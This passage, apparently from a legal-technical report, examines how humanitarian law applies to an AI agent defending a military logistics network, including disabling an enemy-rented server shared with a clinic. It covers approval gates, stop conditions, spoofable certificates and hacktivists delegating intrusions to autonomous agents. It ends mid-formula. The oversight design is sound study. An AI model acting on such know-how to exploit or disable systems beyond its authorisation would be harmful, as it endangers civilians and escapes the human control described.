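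Ireland gives the best reason for the wider view. Under the narrow view, the main rules protecting civilians might not apply when a force shuts down a country's banking or telephone network. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tallinn Workshops on International Law and Cyber Operations* (2023) reports the best reason against the wider view, which came up at a 2023 workshop for government experts. If "attack" is defined very broadly, and one state's attack on another amounts to a resort to armed force, then many incidents that now happen in peacetime would legally start a war.

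The experts behind the *Tallinn Manual* also disagreed. A minority thought that loss of function was never enough to make an operation an attack. The majority thought it could be, but split over how much work the owner must do to restore the system. De Vos (2024), in *Ius in Bello recent trends in cyber*, lists two of the possible tests. One is whether the owner has to replace physical parts, and the other is whether the owner has to reinstall the operating system or certain data. Some people would count any loss of function.

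France counts a temporary outage as an attack if the enemy has to do something to restore the system, such as repairing equipment or reinstalling a network. Flooding a propaganda site with traffic does not count, because France regards that as similar to jamming a radio station. The US manual excludes operations whose effects are only temporary or reversible, but it gives no test for which cyber operations are attacks. Costa Rica counts any disabling of a computer as an attack, even if it is temporary and reversible.

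An agent could carry out option D in several ways, and these states would classify them differently:

| How the agent disables the server | Israel | US manual | France | Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods it with traffic for 24 hours, after which it recovers by itself | No attack | No attack | No attack | Attack |
| Deletes system files, so that the hosting company has to reinstall them | No attack | Unclear | Attack | Attack |
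| Makes it overheat until parts fail | Attack | Attack | Attack | Attack |

The length of an outage may matter less than one would expect. ComplexDiscovery's *When Hacktivists Join the Fight* describes an example from the Cyber Law Toolkit, a collection of legal scenarios, in which a flood of traffic keeps a registry's portal offline for 10 days. The flood damages nothing and does not qualify as an attack.

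The first two rows apply only if nobody gets hurt. Even states with a narrow definition count indirect harm. Israel gives the example of an operation that cuts the power at a military airfield and is expected to make an aircraft crash. If an outage at the clinic is likely to injure a patient, flooding the server is an attack under every reading. A commander who adopts the narrow definition therefore still has to find out who else uses the server.

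Engineers could not just load the states' positions into a table, because sources disagree about what some of those positions are. New Zealand counts a cyber operation as an attack if it causes "physical damage, including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". CCDCOE lists New Zealand among the states that do not require physical damage, but Biggio and Kastelic take the same phrase to mean a permanent and irreversible loss, and classify the position as narrow.

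### Whether data is an object

An agent could also stop the malware's orders by deleting files on the server. The law protects civilian objects, so it matters whether a file is an object. Most of the Tallinn experts thought it was not, because data is intangible and, in their view, outside the ordinary meaning of the word. A 1987 commentary on the protocol had described objects as visible and tangible.

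Only 11 states have addressed whether data is an object. Biggio and Kastelic count seven that say it is, two that say it is not (Israel and Denmark) and two that want more study. Slovenia's government also rejects the idea, so the count of states against should probably be three. Slovenia's position also shows that a state can take the wider view of lost function but the narrower view of data.

Critics of the Tallinn majority argue mainly from the consequences of its position. The ICRC lists medical files, tax records, bank accounts and election rolls among the data that civilians depend on, and warns that excluding them would leave a large gap in protection. At the 2023 workshop, some participants argued that digitizing an object should not reduce its protection, so a legally protected paper archive should not become a lawful target once somebody has scanned it and thrown away the paper.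 Others wanted to protect only some kinds of data, for example by separating program code from content. The objection to this was that if some data is an object, it is hard to explain why the rest is not.

Another proposal was to drop the question and consider only the effects of deleting the data. States on the narrow side already do this to some extent. Slovenia, for example, holds that civilian data is protected if deleting it would likely injure people or damage physical things.

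The readings differ most over important records whose loss injures nobody. Suppose a force wipes the only copy of a town's property register. On the narrow reading this is not an attack, since the disks still work and no one is hurt, and almost the only rule restricting it is the duty of constant care. On the wide reading the force has directly attacked a civilian object, which is a serious violation.

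Rules for medical records are easier to write. Slovenia regards it as unlawful to manipulate data in a way that endangers medical services, even though it does not consider data an object. Drafters can therefore forbid an agent to alter or delete the clinic's records without settling whether data is an object, a question they would have to settle for a bookshop's customer list on the same server.

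Treating data as an object also changes what an attacker may target. Biggio and Kastelic imagine a wiper attack on the power grid that supplies two data centers, one running military simulations and the other storing social security records. The wiper deletes data but damages nothing physical. This counts as an attack under the wide definitions of "attack" and "object", but not under the narrow ones. Under the wide definitions, it is unlawful if the wiper spreads through military and civilian data alike. Those definitions might also require an attacker to erase the military software rather than destroy the building that houses it, if both gave the same advantage, because erasing the software would endanger fewer civilians.

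### What makes something a military objective

An object may lawfully be attacked only if it passes the protocol's two-part test for a military objective. It must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and disabling it must offer a definite military advantage. A tank qualifies by its nature, and a hill may qualify by its location. A rented server could qualify only by its current use or by its purpose, which means the enemy's intended future use. A server that the enemy has abandoned for good fails the test because disabling it would offer no military advantage.

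The law has no middle category for objects that soldiers and civilians share, so an object that passes the test is a military objective even if most of its users are civilians. This matters more for networks than for bridges because, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 99% of military communication runs over civilian infrastructure. According to CCDCOE's page on Austria, that country's position is that not every attack on a shared military objective is lawful, and that the attacker must aim only at the military part where feasible.

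The military part of a server can be very small. If data counts as an object, the program that controls the malware can be a military objective while the clinic's files on the same server remain civilian. If only hardware counts, the target is the whole machine, including the part the clinic uses, and an attacker who uses this definition may see less reason to look for a way to stop just the one program.

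The protocol also covers doubtful cases. If it is unclear whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, for military action, the attacker must presume that he is not. It is debatable whether this covers a commercial server, though most hosting companies' customers are civilians. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it, so US forces need their own rule. A person whose status is in doubt is likewise presumed to be a civilian, and Sweden's 2022 position repeats this presumption.

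A program can easily apply such a presumption once someone has decided how much doubt triggers it. The protocol sets no threshold, so any number in the ROE would be the government's own choice.

### Civilians who take part in hacking

A force may not attack civilians "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. Even if an agent acts only on computers, its report identifying a hacker could lead someone else to shoot that person.

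In 2009 the ICRC published a three-part test for whether a civilian is directly participating in hostilities. The act must be likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy; it must cause that harm directly; and it must be meant to help one side against another. An act causes harm directly if it does so in "one causal step" or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does. Planting a roadside bomb therefore counts as direct participation, but assembling its parts or paying for them does not.

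The IT Army of Ukraine shows how hard the test for direct participation is to apply. Its Telegram channel, where administrators post targets for volunteers to flood with traffic, had about 300,000 subscribers within weeks of Russia's invasion in 2022. The targets have included banks, online pharmacies and food delivery services. A subscriber who never follows the instructions has done nothing, and one who briefly slows down a food delivery site has probably not caused the kind of harm the test requires. A classifier that treated membership of the channel as direct participation would be wrong about many subscribers.

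States also disagree about whether civilians who defend networks are directly participating in hostilities. Slovenia's government says they are if they carry out defensive operations to protect their own side's military objectives. At the 2023 workshop, some participants concluded that a company providing defensive services is not, because it does not cause enough harm. One government might therefore consider a civilian contractor who supervises the agent on the logistics network a lawful target, while another considers the same contractor a protected civilian.

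How long a hacker stays targetable is also unsettled. Austria considers him targetable from his first operation until he stops for good, including during any pauses. The Tallinn experts could not agree on this. Participants at the workshop asked about a hacker who starts a program at home and is in the supermarket while it runs.

AI agents may make the problem worse. Saito, Godsoe and Tan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, argue that the ICRC's test fails when a civilian hands the whole operation to a group of agents. They accept that the test works when a volunteer has a language model write a script and runs it himself, or approves each step that an agent proposes. In their third case, a hacktivist tells a group of agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics company, then walks away. Over hours or days, the agents choose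 which machines to target, write the code and adapt to the defenses.

They argue that the harm is many steps from the hacktivist's act, and that the system makes the decisions in between. A mine or a computer worm is different because whoever releases it has already fixed the rules it will follow. The other way to meet the test is to be an integral part of a coordinated operation, but that requires other people to carry the operation out, and here there are none. It also requires a specific operation, and this one takes shape only after the hacktivist has left. They conclude that the test puts him in the same class as someone who finances weapons, so he keeps his protection from attack. The phrase "for such time as" also loses its meaning, since his own part may last 10 minutes and the intrusion several days.

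Saito and colleagues regard this result as a defect in the test, and it would indeed be strange if a civilian could keep his protection by leaving more of the work to the software. But a court or a government could avoid this result by treating the agents as the hacktivist's weapon. The ICRC's example of a joint operation is a drone strike, in which the overall commander participates directly even though he does not fly the drone or fire the missile. The drone crew knows the target in advance, however, so the comparison rebuts only part of Saito and colleagues' argument.

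The most useful part of the paper for drafters of ROE is a scale of how much a person specifies before launch:

| Level | What the person specifies | What the system chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and each step | Nothing |
| 2 | Target and type of method | The exact technique |
| 3 | Target | The method |
| 4 | A range of targets | Targets within it, and the method |
| 5 | A goal | Everything else |

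Saito and colleagues designed the scale for civilian hackers, but it fits a military agent just as well. "Disable the server at this address" is a level 3 order. The commander has picked the target, and so has made the judgment that distinction requires. "Stop the group behind the malware" is a level 5 order, and the agent would have to make that judgment for every machine it found. A defender can check the level of its own orders by reading them, but it can't do the same for an intruder's orders, because those are on the intruder's computer.

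### What an agent can observe

To apply the test for a military objective, an agent needs to know how the enemy uses the server, what he intends to do with it and who controls it. It cannot observe any of these directly. It has to infer them from records that answer narrower questions:

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Which company holds it, and a rough location | Who rents the machine |
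| Website certificates | Domain names, and sometimes an organization's name | Customers with no public website |
| Traffic with the logistics network | Whether the malware takes orders from the server | What the server does for everyone else |
| The hosting company's files | Who pays, and who shares the machine | Whether the payer is a front, and what he plans |

If the clinic runs a booking page under its own name, the agent might find that name in a public log of certificates within seconds. But finding no such name would prove little, because a triage database may have no public address. Participants at the 2023 workshop noted that targeted data stored in the cloud may be in a neutral country, so the agent would also have to infer the data's location.

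The hosting company's files would be the most helpful, but a company in enemy territory is unlikely to share them. The agent could instead break in and read them. Germany and Costa Rica both hold that intruding into a system and copying data is not an attack, and most participants at the workshop seemed to agree. A force is therefore legally much freer to examine a server than to disable it. The agent would still need authority under its ROE, such as the Sanremo Handbook's measure 131 D on collecting information from other people's systems. The intrusion could also warn the enemy.

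An enemy can also influence what the agent sees. Schmitt (2022), in *International Humanitarian Law and the Conduct of Cyber Hostilities*, points out that the consequences of a cyber attack are hard to map, partly because enemies mask their systems. An enemy who knew that the agent avoided servers with a clinic's certificate could put such a certificate on his own server.

### A list, a classifier or a person

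A no-strike list contains things that a force must not attack. A policy gate can check an address against it instantly and will always get the same result. But the list protects only what someone has already found and entered, and addresses are reassigned. A server's absence from the list is therefore no evidence that it is a military objective. An agent should refuse to attack anything on the list, but should never treat absence from it as permission to attack.

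A classifier can assess servers that nobody has listed. Trained on enough examples, it could recognize medical software from the way a server responds and flag that patients may depend on that server. Engineers can test the classifier by later checking whether the software was medical.

States' positions cannot be used to test a classifier that labels operations as attacks, at least in the cases where those positions conflict. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 12 states with a wide definition would call an outage that harms nobody an attack, and all six with a narrow definition would not. A classifier trained on those 18 answers would score the outage at 67%. Because all 18 answers concern the same facts, the score reflects disagreement over the definition, although it looks like uncertainty about the facts. More answers from the same states would not bring it any closer to 0 or 100%. A threshold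 of 60% would apply the wide definition and one of 70% the narrow definition, so an administrator who changed the setting would be choosing between legal positions, perhaps without knowing it.

A person can't resolve the disagreement either, but an officer can apply his own government's position, ask for missing facts and refuse to decide until he has them. How well this works depends on the officer. Bobenrieth and Watts describe a 2017 exercise in which a lawyer less than a year out of law school was a large headquarters' only legal adviser for three weeks, handling cyber and all other legal matters. They expect this to be common in war because headquarters will split up to avoid missiles. An adviser like that would benefit from a written definition nearly as much as an agent would.

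The government therefore has to choose the reading and put it in the ROE. For a force that follows the French test, the entry might look like this:

```
attack:   an operation expected to cause death, injury or physical
          damage, directly or indirectly, or a loss of function
          that someone must act to restore
data:     civilian data is a civilian object
doubt:    treat the target as civilian and ask the watch officer
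medical:  do not alter, delete or block medical records
```

Since ROE may be stricter than the law, a government can adopt wide definitions without conceding that the law requires them. But it can't use a narrower definition than the one it believes to be law. Allies that share an agent need either the strictest definition any of them holds or separate settings for each country's network.

### Disabling a server in enemy territory

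Under these ROE, whether option D counts as an attack unfortunately depends on the method. If the agent deletes only the program that controls the malware, the enemy has to reinstall it, so this is an attack and the program must be a military objective. If the agent instead floods the whole server for 24 hours, nobody has to repair anything, so this is not an attack unless somebody is likely to get hurt, even though it cuts off every customer on the machine. The line on medical records would stop the flood only if the agent knows about the clinic. A drafter can fix this by borrowing Costa Rica's definition, which counts any disabling of a computer as an attack, however brief. Both methods would then require a military objective, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the flood.

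The enemy's armed forces, or someone working for them, must also be behind the malware. If ordinary criminals run it for money, the server contributes nothing to the enemy's military action, even though the server is in enemy territory and the malware is in a military network. The agent still has to rely on an intelligence report to know who is behind the malware.

If the enemy controls the malware, the server probably passes the first part of the test, because it directs an intrusion into the network that supplies an army. The second part is harder to meet. While option B keeps the malware from reaching the server, disabling the server adds little protection, so the military advantage may be too slight to be definite. If the controllers keep finding new routes past the block, the advantage becomes concrete. The agent can detect this change by counting how often the malware gets through.

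The officer who approves D in advance can use that. His entry in the gate would name the control program as the target, require that option B has failed a set number of times, and record who checked the server's other users and when. The same file should include the estimate of how an outage would affect the clinic. The agent can keep monitoring the public certificates. If a new name appears on the server, it is again unclear who depends on it, and the gate should suspend the approval until someone has checked.

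## How a defensive action harms civilian systems

Before an officer approves option D, disabling the rented server, he has to estimate what would happen to the clinic. An action against one computer can affect others because they share a host or software, code copies itself, one service depends on another, or the defender makes a mistake. Past cases give some idea of how far the harm can go, and in several of them people trying to protect a network caused it.

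### How harm spreads

In 2008 US military specialists dismantled an online forum that extremists were using to plan attacks in Iraq. The operation also disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas, according to a 2010 *Washington Post* report. In 2014 Microsoft got a court order to take over 22 domains from No-IP, a company that lets customers give their computers a fixed name. Microsoft wanted to block about 18,000 names that malware was using and let all other traffic through, but the filtering failed. No-IP said that about 4 million names belonging to 1.8 million customers stopped working. An agent that tried to stop one program on the rented server without affecting the clinic's could fail in the same way.

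In June 2017, Russian military intelligence spread the NotPetya malware through shared software by hiding it in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. Once inside a company, the malware used stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows to copy itself from machine to machine, and it made each one unusable. It also spread from companies' Ukrainian offices to their offices elsewhere. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and the White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

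Stuxnet also copied itself, but its builders limited its damage much more effectively than its spread. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, point out that it needed no instructions from its creators once it was inside the Iranian uranium plant. By late September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. The destructive part ran only when Stuxnet found a particular arrangement of industrial controllers, so owners of other infected computers had to do little more than remove it.

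Self-copying code can do harm even when it is meant to help. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that deleted the Blaster worm and installed the Microsoft patch against it. Welchia's search for new machines to repair took up about three quarters of the capacity of the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet.

The 2022 attack on the satellite company Viasat shows how one service can depend on another. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers entered the management network of Viasat's KA-SAT service, which the Ukrainian military used. They sent commands that overwrote the memory of tens of thousands of modems across Europe. The German manufacturer Enercon could no longer remotely monitor or reset 5,800 wind turbines with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts, although the turbines kept producing electricity. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. A scan of the satellite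 network would have revealed the modems, but probably not the turbines that depended on them.

Defensive software caused one of the largest computer outages on record, with no attacker involved. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a file that made its program read a 21st input value when the program supplied only 20. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. A cyber defense agent needs the same deep access to a computer as CrowdStrike's program and can make the same kind of mistake.

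### Commands sent to private machines

Option C, sending a clean-up command to infected civilian machines, has several precedents. One involves PlugX, malware that hackers working for China had spread through USB drives. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over an abandoned internet address that infected machines still contacted for instructions. It found that the malware had a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI got nine warrants and had the command sent to about 4,258 computers in the United States, finishing in January 2025. The FBI had tested the command first and reported that it did not affect the computers' normal functions. Sekoia let other governments decide whether to have machines in their countries cleaned.

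The PlugX operation was unusually safe because the command already existed, it removed only the malware, and courts or governments had approved its use. An agent carrying out option C might have to write its own command and run it on systems it has never seen. Even if that command broke only 1 machine in 1,000, that would be about four of 4,258 machines or 1,000 of a million, and some of those might be in places like the clinic.

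### Which harms count

The proportionality rule for attacks in armed conflict covers civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. States that treat loss of function as damage would also count systems that stop working. *Cyber Operations*, a chapter in the 2015 edition of the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, excludes inconvenience, temporary losses and "remote harms". A short internet outage would generally not count, nor would the sales enemy businesses lose because of it. But under the chapter's guidance, attackers should still consider civilian computers networked to the target, and even operations that are not attacks should not inconvenience civilians unnecessarily.

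The ICRC wants a wider reading. It has warned a UN working group against interpretations that focus only on physical damage, according to Digital Watch's *New rules protecting from consequences of cyberattacks may be needed*. In the Viasat case, the dead modems would count on a wide reading because someone had to reset or replace them. The turbines are a harder case because they kept working and their owners lost only the ability to monitor them. If a turbine had then caught fire because nobody saw the warning, the damage would count on any reading, provided the attacker should have expected it.

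### Indirect effects and what an attacker should expect

An indirect effect reaches its victim through another event. For example, an outage prevents a nurse from seeing a patient's allergy, and the nurse gives the wrong drug. The ICRC holds that an attacker must take foreseeable indirect effects into account, and the Tallinn experts also included those the attacker should expect. The US exclusion of "remote" harms may be nearly equivalent, but the chapter does not specify how many steps make a harm remote. A drafter could tell an agent to follow dependencies for two steps, but that limit would be arbitrary because the nurse's mistake and a bookshop's lost sale are both about two steps from the server.

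The word "expected" refers to what the attacker should have known beforehand. In the 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, a UN tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. A commander who did not try to find out who else used the server would therefore have a weak legal defense. An agent complicates this because it may find new information after the commander has approved the action. If it finds the clinic's name in a certificate and goes ahead, the state could hardly argue that the information was unavailable.

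Lawyers disagree about how to count harms that are possible but unlikely. Most of the Tallinn experts thought a harm should count in full if the attacker reasonably expects it, and not at all otherwise. A minority would give an unlikely harm less weight. Engineers usually multiply each harm by its probability, so a program that calculates expected losses implements the minority view.

### Estimating damage from bombs

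The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Damage Estimate Methodology* (2015), an edition since replaced, describes how the US military estimates collateral damage from conventional weapons. An analyst first confirms the target, then looks up the weapon's "collateral effects radius" in a table and measures that distance from the target. If that area contains no civilian buildings or other protected objects, the estimate is low and the attack can go ahead under the stated conditions. Otherwise, the analyst moves to the next of five levels and looks for a way to shrink the area, such as a different weapon or a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground.

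At the first three levels, the radius marks the distance beyond which a person standing in the open in a summer uniform has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. At the fourth level, the limit is less than 1% structural damage to nearby buildings. At the fifth, the analyst estimates casualties, and if the estimate is above a cut-off in the ROE, the decision goes to a higher authority. US doctrine dropped the cut-off number in 2018. A Human Rights Watch official told Defense Daily that without one, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable.

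The numbers come from weapon tests, combat observations and physics models, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned commanders not to treat them as "ground truth" and said that estimates go out of date. CICDE (2014), the French forces' doctrine center, also presents its method as an aid to decisions. The US method leaves out weapons that malfunction, people who happen to be passing, and secondary explosions, which nobody can measure or predict consistently. According to a footnote, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target, which changing the radius can't correct.

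### Why the method transfers poorly to networks

The 2015 method does not apply to "IRCs", which in US doctrine at the time meant information-related capabilities, including cyber operations. The main problem is that the method relies on physical distance. A bomb's effects weaken as they travel, so a house two kilometers away is safe. A cyber operation can disconnect a wind turbine in another country without affecting the computer in the next rack. The method also leaves out secondary effects, which are often most of the harm in a network. To estimate that harm, an analyst would need a map of dependencies instead of a circle around the target, and much of that information is found only in private contracts or known only to system administrators.

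Cyber tools are also harder to test than bombs, which behave much the same from year to year. A software update can change how a cyber tool works or stop it from working. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's weapon tester pushes for better assessments of offensive cyber tools* quotes a remark that such capabilities "rarely last six months". Testers also lacked information about the targets and the defenses around them.

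US methods for estimating collateral harm appear far less developed for cyber operations than for physical weapons. *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program* (2025), a report from the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, describes detonating a munition buried under a two-story structure to study the debris, and a program for laser weapons that draws zones around a target where reflected light could injure the eyes of friendly troops. The equivalent tool for cyber operations, COLE, models networks, looks for weaknesses and predicts the effect on the target. DOT&E mentions no estimate of the effect on civilians, though a classified version may have one. One task in a Defense Department list of cyber jobs on the DoD Cyber Exchange is to help develop a method for estimating collateral effects in cyberspace, so the department apparently had no settled method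 when it wrote the list.

Parts of the older method carry over. *Fighting power, targeting and cyber operations* (2014) concludes that the usual targeting process suits cyber operations if planners pay special attention to collateral damage. The 2015 US method allowed computer networks that serve hospitals or water systems onto the no-strike list, with their internet addresses and the locations of their machines. Staff could enter them by hand at the time because the database was built for places with coordinates. An agent could also copy the rule that a high estimate of collateral damage goes to a higher commander, but it lacks a good source for the estimate. *Avoiding civilian harm during military cyber operations* (Mačák and Lawson, 2021) describes a January 2020 meeting where experts brought together by the ICRC discussed how to assess and measure civilian harm from cyber operations.

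### Maathuis's models

The most detailed public attempt to build an estimator is *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment for targeting* (Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg, 2020). Maathuis and her colleagues studied five past operations, including Stuxnet and NotPetya, interviewed 40 military commanders, and then wrote rules in fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. For example, the model scores a target's links to civilian systems from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 makes the target one-third "connected" and one-third "not connected", so rules for both cases apply and the model combines their results.

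The model has three layers. The first takes 11 inputs:

- the aim of the operation and the type of cyber weapon;
- the target's legal status, its type, its vulnerability, its defenses, its internet connection and its links to other systems;
- whether the other systems are civilian, what type they are, and how well defended.

It uses these to estimate the type and probability of effects on the target and on others. The second layer sorts the effects into military advantage, collateral damage and "military disadvantage", meaning unintended harm to friendly or neutral forces. The third labels the operation proportional or disproportional. The 11 inputs don't include the length of an outage or the number of people who depend on a system. In the server case, the clinic's appointments and its triage records would both be entered as civilian data.

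Four military experts tested the model on two invented operations. In one, malware makes a terrorist drone fly at random so that it misses a president giving a speech in a city center. Three of the experts judged this disproportionate, which matched the model's result. In the other, a flood of network traffic shuts down a civilian port's fuel pump so that a ship carrying chemical weapons cannot refuel. All four experts judged this proportionate, again matching the model's result. But the experts supplied the input values, so the test shows only that the model can produce the same verdict as people who give it their own estimates. It does not show whether those estimates were right, and two cases would be too few to establish that.

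Maathuis's later models cover military operations in general. In *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2026), Maathuis trained a program to assess proportionality from four inputs. Injuries, deaths and military advantage are each rated low, medium or high, and damage to objects is yes or no, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 possible cases. The program earned 10 points for matching an expert rule and lost 10 for a mismatch. It reached 100% accuracy on all 54 cases, but it had trained on those same cases, so a lookup table would have done as well.

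*System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2026) uses the 54 cases to test what happens if psychological harm counts as injury. The number of proportional cases fell from 34 to 30, although the other paper has 32. This comparison can help a government decide which harms its ROE should count. It doesn't help an agent with the inputs, because someone still has to predict whether injuries will be low, medium or high.

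### Precautions as design requirements

An attacker's duties do not end once the expected harm is small enough. *Cyber Operations* requires feasible precautions even when the harm would not be excessive. Engineers can build many of these into an agent:

| Duty | Design requirement |
|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians | Check who else uses a system before acting on it, and monitor those users afterwards |
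| Choose the means that does least harm | Try the narrowest action first; run only on listed machines; never self-copy outside the defender's network |
| Suspend or cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Check the approval before every step; stop on command, at a set time, or when a civilian service fails |
| Take other feasible steps to reduce harm | Save whatever the action changes, and test that it can be restored |

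The first row covers more than attacks because the duty of constant care applies to all military operations. Even option A, isolating the 40 logistics machines, could affect civilians if one of those machines orders supplies for a refugee camp. The party under attack has duties too. The owner of the logistics network should keep it separate from civilian systems where feasible, so that an intrusion is less likely to spread to them.

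A cyber operation may be a better choice of means than a bomb because its effects can be temporary. *Cyber Operations* does not make this choice an obligation, partly because an enemy who has seen a cyber tool once may be able to block it next time. Within a cyber operation, limiting spread is the easiest requirement to enforce. A program without code for copying itself cannot spread on its own as NotPetya did, and a policy gate can block the agent from writing such code. Checking a machine's configuration before acting, as Stuxnet did, gives further protection if the program reaches the wrong machine.

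Suspending an attack requires a working connection. An agent that has lost its radio link can safely continue many internal measures, but under option D it should treat a lost link as an order to stop. An expiry time ends the attack if the stop command fails. For the port operation, the experts suggested, among other things, that the tool confirm the pump had shut down and then stop at once. For the rented server, the agent could test the clinic's booking page every minute and halt if the page stopped responding. This test would catch some failures but miss one confined to the triage database.

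A reversal has to work even on a machine that the change has already broken, and CrowdStrike's correction did not. An agent should therefore try a change on a few machines first, wait, and continue only if they still work. Waiting is sensible for option C, because a delay does the defender little harm while option B, blocking the traffic at the boundary, is in place. For option A, a delay could let the malware reach more machines. The commander has to decide how long the agent may wait.

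### What disabling the server might do to the clinic

Suppose the agent tries to delete only the program that controls the malware, so any effect on the clinic would be unintended. Suppose also that the officer's staff produce these estimates, with 12 hours as the time the hosting company would need to restore the records:

| Outcome | Chance | Hours lost | Chance × hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No civilian effect | 70% | 0 | 0 |
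| The clinic loses its appointments | 25% | 12 | 3 |
| The clinic loses its triage records | 5% | 12 | 0.6 |

The expected loss is 3 hours of appointments and 0.6 hours (36 minutes) of triage records. These are averages, and the clinic will lose either nothing or 12 hours. The two figures should not be added together, because the smaller one may matter much more. Patients who lose appointments wait or come back another day, which the US manual might treat as inconvenience. But without triage records, a nurse may not know which patient needs a doctor first, and any resulting injury would count on every reading of the law.

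The officer would have very poor estimates of these percentages. Suppose his staff found records of 20 similar operations in which no clinic lost its triage records. That would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true chance of up to about 14%. At 14%, the expected loss would rise from 36 minutes to 1 hour and 40 minutes. There may be no comparable records, in which case the 5% would be a guess. The 12 hours are uncertain too, since Maersk needed about ten days to rebuild its network.

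Learning more about this particular server would help more than improving the formula. If the force inspects the server first and finds that the clinic copies its triage records to a computer in the building every hour, the chance of losing them falls to almost zero. If the server holds the only copy, an estimate of 12 hours may be far too optimistic.

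## Whether proportionality can be calculated

The officer's staff expect that if he disables the rented server (option D), the clinic would lose, on average, 3 hours of appointments and 0.6 hours of triage records. To decide whether he may go ahead, he also has to know what the army would gain and whether the harm would be excessive compared with that gain. An agent acting without him would have to make the same comparison, which it could do only if somebody had turned it into a calculation or trained a model to imitate it.

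### The rule and its parts

Article 51(5)(b) of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks that may be expected to incidentally kill or injure civilians or damage civilian objects if the harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* explains that the rule covers only incidental harm from an attack on a military objective. If the target itself is civilian, the attack is unlawful however much the attacker would gain. A program therefore has to check the target before it weighs harm against advantage, because in a single overall score a large advantage could outweigh the target's civilian status.

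The staff's estimates supply the expected harm, but the advantage is harder to quantify. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol takes "concrete and direct" to mean substantial and relatively close, which excludes gains that are barely perceptible or would appear only in the long term. Six hours without orders to the malware are a concrete advantage if a fuel convoy is loading then, but the hope that the enemy will hesitate before the next intrusion is not. Several states, including the United Kingdom and Germany, declared when they joined the protocol that they assess the advantage from an attack as a whole rather than from its separate parts. If D were one of five simultaneous operations against enemy servers, an agent assigned to one server could not work out the advantage from what it saw there.

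The protocol does not define "excessive" or attach a ratio to it. In a 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court said that soldiers may shoot back at a sniper on his porch even if they hit a passer-by, but may not bomb the whole building from the air and harm dozens of residents. Most of the difficult cases fall between these two examples. INSS (2023), an Israeli institute for security studies, concludes that there is no general formula and that people usually decide by balancing the reasons in each case.

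Courts judge a commander by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the same information, whatever happened afterwards. In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of a UN tribunal wrote that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh military advantage and civilian harm differently. It chose the commander's values as the standard, but accepted that commanders with different training and national histories would not always agree in close cases. This standard is awkward to program because it allows several right answers and defines them by a reasonable commander's judgment.

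The law gives commanders some protection from hindsight. Margulies, in his 2021 chapter in Liivoja and Väljataga, compares the protocol with the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. Under the statute, an attack is a war crime only if the attacker knows that the civilian harm will be "clearly excessive", so an attack can break the protocol's rule without being a war crime. Such an attack is still unlawful, so a drafter should not write rules that let an agent make it. Margulies would also give careful states extra leeway, but he proposes this for self-defense and countermeasures. In an attack during a war, the precautions he describes would satisfy the separate duty to take precautions, but they would not make excessive harm acceptable.

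### A ceiling on civilian harm

A government can avoid part of the problem by setting a number of expected civilian deaths at which somebody more senior must make the decision. US doctrine set such cut-offs until 2018, and US forces called them non-combatant casualty values. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) repeats two of them from the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, who worked from leaked documents and testimony. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the secretary of defense or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, the cut-off for strikes in cities was reportedly 35.

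A program can apply a ceiling instantly if it has an estimate, a unit of harm and somebody to pass the decision to. But a ceiling doesn't account for military advantage. With a ceiling of 30, a strike expected to kill 29 civilians to destroy one empty truck would not go to a senior official, although it would be excessive by any standard. A strike expected to kill 31 would be referred, although it might be lawful if it stopped the shelling of a city. The ceiling only determines who decides, so a junior commander still has to judge whether a strike below it is proportionate. If an agent replaces that commander, nobody makes that judgment.

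Deaths are also the wrong unit for most cyber operations. A government could instead set a ceiling of one hour of lost triage records, but it would have to specify whether the ceiling applied to the average loss or the worst outcome. Option D's average loss is 0.6 hours, which is below the ceiling, but its worst outcome is 12 hours. If the chance of loss were 14%, which the staff could not rule out, the average would also exceed the ceiling and D would go to the minister. An agent could also carry out three operations with an average loss of 0.6 hours each without reaching the ceiling, unless the gate kept a running total.

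### A weighted comparison

To bring the advantage back in, a programmer can give each kind of harm and each kind of gain a number of points. An attack then counts as excessive when

*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ > *k* × *v* × *a*

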